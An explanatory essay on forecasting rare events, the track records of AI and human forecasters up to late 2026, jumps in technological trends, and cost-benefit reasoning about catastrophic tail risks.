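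Some arguments in the exchange are weaker. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to disclose how well his investment strategies against crashes had performed. Taleb and colleagues said that judging a mathematical claim by one track record was unscientific, but then argued from track records themselves by asking why superforecasters were not rich. They also asked why the superforecasters did not forecast elections, which Good Judgment now does.

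Taleb's mathematics shows that a single exceedance probability cannot measure the danger in an unbounded domain, but the probability is still useful because P_K appears in the formula for G_K. If α stays the same, halving P_K halves the expected loss. Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate α from centuries of wars, but the theory does not take into account this month's troop movements, which a good forecaster can use to adjust P_K. A forecast alone is also enough for some decisions. An embassy deciding whether to evacuate its staff needs to know whether fighting will reach the city, and the war's eventual death toll hardly affects the choice.

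Tetlock's evidence establishes that some people are reliably better than others at estimating moderate probabilities a few months ahead, but not that they can estimate a tail. They could try by answering the same question at several thresholds, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking for whole distributions. Suppose forecasters put the chance of more than a million deaths at 2 per cent and the chance of more than ten million at 0.1 per cent. In a Pareto tail, this implies an α of about 1.3 and an expected loss of about 4.3 times K · P_K. If their second answer were 0.2 per cent instead, α would be 1 and the expected loss would be infinite unless losses had an upper limit. The estimate of expected loss therefore depends on whether people can distinguish a 0.1 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance.

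### Very small probabilities

That distinction is hard to teach or test in tournaments. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave an event a 0.1 per cent chance scores 0.998 if it happens, and one who gave it 0.01 per cent scores 0.9998, so the tenfold difference between their forecasts almost disappears. Tetlock and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for such questions, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened. The two forecasters would then score 6.9 and 9.2, and someone who said the event was impossible would receive an infinite penalty.

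Changing the scoring rule does not solve the shortage of events to score. Suppose that 1,000 independent events each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 scores better under either rule than one who gave the true probability. Tetlock and colleagues mention other measures that statisticians have designed for rare events. They also describe their opponents' view that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about the most extreme events. A 2022 tournament on risks to human survival collected forecasts of this kind, and most of them cannot yet be scored.

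The format of a question can also change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Their answers were thousands of times lower when they gave odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, than when they gave percentages. Many people seem to use "1 per cent" to mean "very unlikely", so averaging such answers can greatly overstate a tiny risk. The experiment cannot show which format is more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability, but it does show that small probabilities from untrained respondents may depend more on how the question is asked than on the size of the risk.

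Betting markets have a related problem, the favourite–longshot bias, in which people pay too much for contracts on unlikely outcomes and too little for those on likely ones. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites research that found this bias in prediction markets. If it applies to a question about war, the probability may be well below 3 per cent when the contract's price is 3 cents.

### A million resolved questions

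Public platforms now provide much more evidence than the IARPA tournaments did. In a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analysed about a million resolved questions and contracts from the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and from Metaculus. These covered twelve subjects and ran for anything from hours to years. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that events given a probability of p per cent happened about p per cent of the time.

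The averages hide errors in subjects where mistakes can do serious harm. According to a Hebrew account of the study (Blizovsky, 2026), the platforms systematically overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. Overestimating conflict would tend to cause false alarms rather than missed wars, but this bias is not a safety margin, because a platform can overestimate the chance of the average clash and still underestimate the chance of the largest.

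The preprint *The knowability of the future* concluded that the future may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published abstract is more careful and adds that the platforms do not provide certainty about individual events. Both versions fit the data, but neither settles the dispute between Taleb and Tetlock. A million contracts are not a million independent tests, since many can depend on the same election or war, and a ten-year sample contains very few extreme events of any kind.

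The contracts also don't show how far an outcome will exceed their thresholds. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* identifies risk monitoring as the area where these markets best match what readers want to know, and gives the example of a question about whether the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. Such a contract pays the same for 10,001 cases as for a million. A health agency could use the price to decide whether to order more vaccine, but would need other information to decide how much.

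Forecasting also requires someone to think of the question. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from banks and political-risk analysts and found that only 16 per cent named the event that later moved markets. Deciding afterwards which event moved markets leaves room for hindsight bias, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, the finding points to a kind of failure that the Brier score does not measure, because forecasters are scored only on questions that someone asked.

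### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems can now answer ordinary tournament questions about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which is based on the institute's test comparing the two. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the results are statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

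Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of ten AI forecasting systems, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers the bots cannot see. It compares the teams by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did.

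| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring result, which is based on 99 questions. The 95 per cent range runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could be due to chance. They did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions and better on the 21 questions that asked for a continuous quantity. If that advantage held up in a larger sample, it would be relevant to Taleb's complaint, because a forecast of a quantity describes its size as well as whether it passes a threshold.

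Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was smaller still and could also easily have arisen by chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weak forecasters made the combination worse.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the test's "market questions" include whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. The company says its clients ask about unfamiliar political situations with little data. It also suspects that AI systems may largely copy the market prices supplied with some questions. It notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

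*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared every forecaster on ForecastBench with the market price it was given. By 11 August 2026 it had covered 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about 25 of 500 forecasters with no real advantage would pass a test with a 5 per cent error rate by luck. One AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Parity between people and AI systems on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as a market. That would be useful where no market exists only if the AI systems can forecast well without being given the price.

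AI systems have been weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought that current systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and the institute is preparing a new test.

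People choosing a policy usually need to know what difference an action would make, which is a causal question. A forecast may not answer it. For example, a bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the election. A forecaster could correctly say that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins, even though voting for the opposition does nothing to cause one. AI systems might separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

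The institute's researchers plan to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can return to a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see the full range of outcomes. These tests could show whether a system distinguishes causes from coincidences, though success in the game would not prove that the system would succeed in the real world. With enough replays, the researchers could also test forecasts of outcomes that happen once in 10,000 games.

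The prompts people give AI systems may make them slow to recognise rare events. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for most tournament questions but works less well for a technology that is changing quickly. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI year after year.

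## Foreseeing breaks in technology

Some technological advances depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no method can foresee such discoveries. The preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) sets out the argument in five steps.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
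3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no science of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. "Historicism", Popper's name for doctrines that claim to foresee where history is going, therefore fails in its basic aim. Marxism was one of his main targets.

Popper supports step 2 with the logical argument that anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. A physicist who could write down the equations of general relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory fifteen years before Einstein, rather than predicted it.

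The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people can still estimate its date, cost and practical effects. An engineer can expect batteries to be a third cheaper in five years without knowing which change in their chemistry will lower the price. Step 3 therefore holds only for the parts of history that depend on what a discovery turns out to be, and only for predictions made with certainty. A critic writing for Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and did not say they were inevitable. Whether or not that is true of Marx, most technology forecasters offer tendencies and probabilities.

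### Extending a trend

Many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and forecasters extend the trend with one of two rules. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If C is the cost, t the time in years and Q the number of units made so far, then

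Moore's law: C = A · e^(−gt)

Wright's law: C = B · Q^(−b)

When production grows exponentially, as Q = e^(rt), Wright's law becomes C = B · e^(−brt), which is Moore's law with g = br. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) reports that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right. Their forecasts differ when the growth rate of production changes. For example, if a government suddenly buys huge numbers of solar panels, Wright's law predicts a faster fall in price, but Moore's law does not.

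Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested Moore's law on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates with only the data available then. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock whose effect persists. Their model also allows successive shocks to be correlated, but a simpler version without this correlation shows where the forecast errors come from. Let σ be the typical size of a yearly shock, and suppose a forecaster estimates the average change from m past years and forecasts τ years ahead.

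- The τ future shocks add up to a variance of τσ².
- The estimated average has a variance of σ²/m. Using it for τ years multiplies that by τ².

The variance of the forecast error is therefore σ²(τ + τ²/m). If yearly shocks are about 15 per cent, forecasts are typically off by the following factor in either direction.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 25 yearly changes |
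|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

After adjusting for such differences, Farmer and Lafond found that the errors of many technologies followed the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be, even for a technology with a short record. In an earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 per cent for each year ahead, so if the error starts near zero, looking twice as far ahead roughly quadruples the logarithmic error.

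These error ranges apply to technologies that already have a record, so they don't cover the arrival of a different technology that does the same job much better.

### Jumps in past trends

The research group AI Impacts searched history for such arrivals. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a rise to 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, so it came 95 years early. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

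*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs, and found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and twelve of the trends had at least one such jump. The table lists six of the ten events, with explanations from the paper.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | What lay behind it |
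|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Messages no longer had to travel by ship |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | Germany wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft became able to fly far enough |
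| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | A new source of energy and a huge investment |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 | A ballistic missile has to be very fast to go that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | A class of materials that researchers had discovered a year before |

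AI Impacts studied trends where it expected to find jumps, so its figures are at best an upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 5 per cent over fifty years. Yet these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend.

Some of the jumps could have been foreseen from a different trend. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, no faster than the best ocean liners a few years later. Aircraft then improved for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly that far. Grace points out that plotting the speed of rockets separately from that of aircraft would likewise have made it possible to forecast the jump of 1957. The superconductors were different, because physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity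 above about 30 kelvin, and the 1987 material superconducted at over 90.

The size of a jump depends on the curve it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships were growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits their growth better. Famous inventions do not always produce large jumps either. Penicillin produced no jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths, and AlexNet, a 2012 program famous for its success at labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

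Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, forecasters who see a jump should expect fast progress to continue rather than return to the old rate.

### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1945

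No one could have predicted nuclear weapons from the history of explosives. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. The warning signs were in physics, and only some physicists could recognize them.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the type of reaction he was discussing, which was produced by firing protons at nuclei. Nearly all the protons missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released.

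Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was irritated by a newspaper report of the speech. He later said he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, particles James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, one reaction would lead to two, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

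Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element could sustain one, and his experiments with beryllium and indium failed. In Rome, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but thought he had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch recognised it as nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. Within months, teams in Paris and New York confirmed that fission releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

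In 1933 Szilard could describe the property that would make nuclear power possible, but not which element had it, or whether any did. This fits Popper's argument, since nobody knew the content of the discovery. Szilard's condition was still useful, because he knew from it what to look for and what it would mean if someone found it. By the summer of 1939 any nuclear physicist could see that a bomb might be possible, though many thought it would need an impractical amount of uranium. In 1945 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, knew roughly what their weapon would do and when it would be ready, but the people of Hiroshima did not.

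Rutherford's judgement about known reactions was sound, but he mistakenly extended it to all possible reactions. People remember Szilard only because a suitable element turned out to exist. Historians rarely collect the many equally ingenious ideas that came to nothing, so it is easy to conclude too much from Rutherford's mistake.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts that people write down and score afterwards avoid this selection. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

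Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
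| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology by expecting too much progress, so they were not simply pessimistic about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

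Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

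The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust, but it found no significant link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any risk by 2100. With only 38 questions, many of which a simple rule could easily answer, it could have missed a weak link. For now, comparing forecasters' short-run scores cannot settle disagreements about whether AI could end humanity.

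### AI forecasts up to December 2026

Most forecasts of AI progress stayed too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions covering the previous eighteen months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI specialists somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

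| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
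| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest miss is in the last row. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematics problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one that year. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) records that on 8 September OpenAI published an unreleased model's solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow.

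Superforecasters then gave a 10 per cent chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades but could not foresee the proof. Terence Tao had recently speculated that one found with AI's help might come in 2050.

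Other forecasts were much better. In a survey that the research group Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. They were also very close on a test of machine-learning research. They forecast 62 per cent on a cybersecurity test where the actual score was 82, and 88 per cent on a software-repair test where it was 81. Their worst error was on the combined yearly revenue of three leading AI companies, which they forecast at $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

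Todd overestimated revenue for 2026, though the outcome may still fall within his stated range. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total economic output.

### When AI might match human professionals

Current forecasts for more general AI differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel on AI progress. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says the panel includes more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median specialist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before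 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median specialist expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The date 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that such AI does not arrive this century. Including that chance puts the probability of its arrival by 2050 at roughly 40 per cent, so the date by which it is more likely than not is somewhat later. The panel answered before AI solved either Millennium Problem. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person between three and four hours. A model reached that reliability on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

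Half of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 per cent expected this by 2040. This standard is harder to meet because it seems to include physical work, so the difference in definition cannot explain their earlier dates. The organisers recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, which probably attracted people who expect rapid change.

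Those who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally accurate about 2025. This can happen because people can agree on next year's test scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose median date was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. A crucial part of their disagreement is how far progress on tests carries over to real work, which another year of rising scores won't settle.

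### Why the forecasts were too low

Many forecasters probably compared AI with the wrong past cases. Between 2000 and the summer of 2026, mathematicians solved one Millennium Problem, the Poincaré conjecture. One solution in 26 years is about 4 per cent a year, close to the 5 per cent that forecasters gave. But that is the rate for human mathematicians, and by then AI systems were improving at mathematics every few months. Todd describes a similar mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

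He also misread test scores. He writes that on a test where progress is steady, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. One way to allow for this is to extend the trend in the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage. FrontierMath scores rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. At the same pace, the score would have reached about 89 per cent by mid-September 2026, close to the actual 94. But one new model had already scored 24 per cent at the end of 2024, and a trend that starts from there gives only 54 per cent. Extending the trend would have been better than expecting a return to the old pace, but the forecast depends heavily on where the trend begins.

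Another possible cause is feedback. If AI systems speed up AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and progress accelerates. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports strong disagreement about the size of this effect, and surveyed eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters to find out where they differ. Williams suggests that the skills behind the Riemann proof resemble those needed to improve AI models, though he says nobody knows whether faster progress will follow. Feedback may have contributed to the misses of 2026, but it is a poor explanation for those of the 2022 tournament, because the models of 2023 and 2024 did much less AI research.

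Alexander reports that some specialists doubt that the poor forecasts about AI need explaining. The questions about AI are closely related, so one surprise can make good forecasters look bad on all of them. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But better language models helped to produce all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3 per cent, the probability of the least likely one. The poor result could then be fairly ordinary bad luck rather than incompetence.

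Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole period from 2022 to 2026. Forecasters could start again from the new level after each surprise, so another miss in the same direction required another surprise. Some forecasters in the survey of 421 people also got several of the 2025 scores nearly right. Most of the error therefore probably came from poor comparisons with the past and too little weight on the recent trend. Luck probably contributed too, and feedback may have done so lately. Following the fastest recent trend does not always work, since forecasters who expected rapid progress in hydrogen and carbon capture were wrong.

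## Deciding how much protection to buy when probabilities are unreliable

People often have to pay for protection before forecasters agree about the danger. Suppose a port can spend $10 million a year on protection against a storm surge that would otherwise cost it $1 billion. Engineers estimate the yearly chance of such a surge at anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

The usual method is to multiply the loss by its annual probability and compare the result with the yearly cost of protection. At 0.1 per cent the protection is worth $1 million a year, and at 5 per cent it is worth $50 million. The break-even probability, 1 per cent, lies within the range of estimates, so the decision depends on which engineer's estimate the port uses.

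Sunstein (2024) explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that a range of estimates is enough to make a decision when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without a more precise estimate. The port could likewise decide from a range if the engineers' lowest estimate were 1.5 per cent.

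Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives different answers depending on how the engineers express their estimates. If they use annual probabilities, the average is 2.55 per cent, the protection is worth $25.5 million a year, and the port should buy it. They could instead use average intervals between surges, from 20 to 1,000 years. If every interval is equally likely, the average annual probability is 0.4 per cent, the protection is worth $4 million a year, and the port should not buy it. Sunstein calls assigning equal probabilities essentially arbitrary.

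The port could also wait for more data. Until 2023, US government guidance recommended that agencies consider this option, but it also warned that delay has costs. Data on rare events also accumulate slowly. Even if the true probability of a surge were 5 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in twenty years would be 36 per cent, and the chance of seeing none would stay above 5 per cent for almost sixty years.

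### The dismal theorem

The port at least knows the most it can lose. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that when nobody knows the limit of the loss, the expected loss in a cost-benefit analysis can become infinite. He calls this result the "dismal theorem".

The theorem concerns marginal utility, the extra welfare people get from one more unit of consumption. It is higher for poor people than for rich ones. Economists often write it as C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a common estimate, each halving of consumption multiplies marginal utility by four. In the theorem, the expected marginal utility of future consumption diverges. This quantity determines how much people should give up today to secure one more unit for the future.

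1. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread. The probability of a very deep fall then shrinks faster than marginal utility grows, and the expected value is finite.
2. In practice people must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into one called Student's t, whose tail follows a power law.
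3. Marginal utility still grows fourfold with each halving of consumption, but the probability now falls too slowly to compensate, and the expected value is infinite.

For example, suppose the number of halvings has a tail exponent of 10. Going from 10 halvings to 20 divides the probability by about 1,000 but multiplies marginal utility by about a million. More data would increase the tail exponent, but with any finite amount of data, marginal utility eventually grows faster than the probability falls.

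The result depends on three assumptions: consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, people remain averse to risk however poor they become, and we have only limited experience with which to rule out a very large spread. Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's collapse, and does not conclude that society should spend everything it has. If η is 2 and he values civilisation, per person, at 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1 per cent. Under the theorem, expected marginal utility rises without limit as this valuation does.

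Weitzman applied this to climate change using what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". From 22 studies and an allowance for carbon released by warming soils, he estimated about a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, but the mathematical argument does not depend on his figures.

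### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that its conditions often hold. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of a rule on how far from a geological fault people must build. Officials could work out the best distance for earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer ones. If the distance levels off, ordinary analysis works, even if rare earthquakes affect the answer. The dismal theorem applies when the distance keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, and no best distance exists.

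A heavy tail alone does not produce that case. If the chance that consumption falls below a low level c is proportional to c^a, the probability density is proportional to c^(a−1). Multiplying this density by the marginal utility, c^(−η), and integrating from zero gives a total that is finite if a is greater than η and infinite otherwise.

Nordhaus estimated *a* from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of the overlapping periods. For falls above roughly 15 per cent, *a* was about 4.2, and he concluded that the tail was not heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

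The evidence is weaker for the worst collapses. For falls of more than 70 per cent, Nordhaus's estimate of a is 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, so a value below 2 is quite possible. The most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia. He also calculates that an exponent of 3 would require η to be at least 4, but the correct threshold is 3, because he applies a condition on the density to an exponent estimated from cumulative probabilities. National collapses may also be a poor guide to a global one, because a ruined country can receive help from abroad.

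Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include any policy. If no existing measure could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do is no reason to spend more on those measures.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argued that the finite number that remains depends on how one removes the infinity. No data can show which floor is right, yet in the formula above, with a = 1 and η = 2, lowering the floor from 1 per cent of today's consumption to 0.1 per cent makes the expected marginal utility about ten times as large.

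He also doubted that society could wait to see how bad climate change becomes and then correct course. By his figures, about 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere remains after 100 years, and about 20 per cent after 1,000.

Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that expected values are generally infinite, but Weitzman's point about cut-offs still holds. An analyst can check whether a result depends on the cut-off by repeating the calculation with several limits on the worst loss. If the recommendation changes each time, it depends mostly on the chosen limit, and the analyst should not present it as a finding about costs and benefits. The port does not have this problem because its loss cannot exceed $1,000 million.

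### Ruin

The port's calculation changes if a surge would close it for good. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, so a risk of ruin that seems acceptable once may be unacceptable when repeated. If the chance of such a surge is 1 per cent a year, the port's chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. It is 90 per cent at the engineers' lowest estimate of the risk and 0.6 per cent at their highest.

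Averages can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose an investor stakes everything each year on a bet with a 99 per cent chance of a 5 per cent gain and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. The expected gain is almost 4 per cent a year. After a century, investors' average wealth is about 48 times the original stake, but 63 per cent of them have nothing and the rest have about 131 times their stake. The average describes a large group that pools its winnings, so it is a poor guide for someone who bets alone and cannot use the winnings of others to start again.

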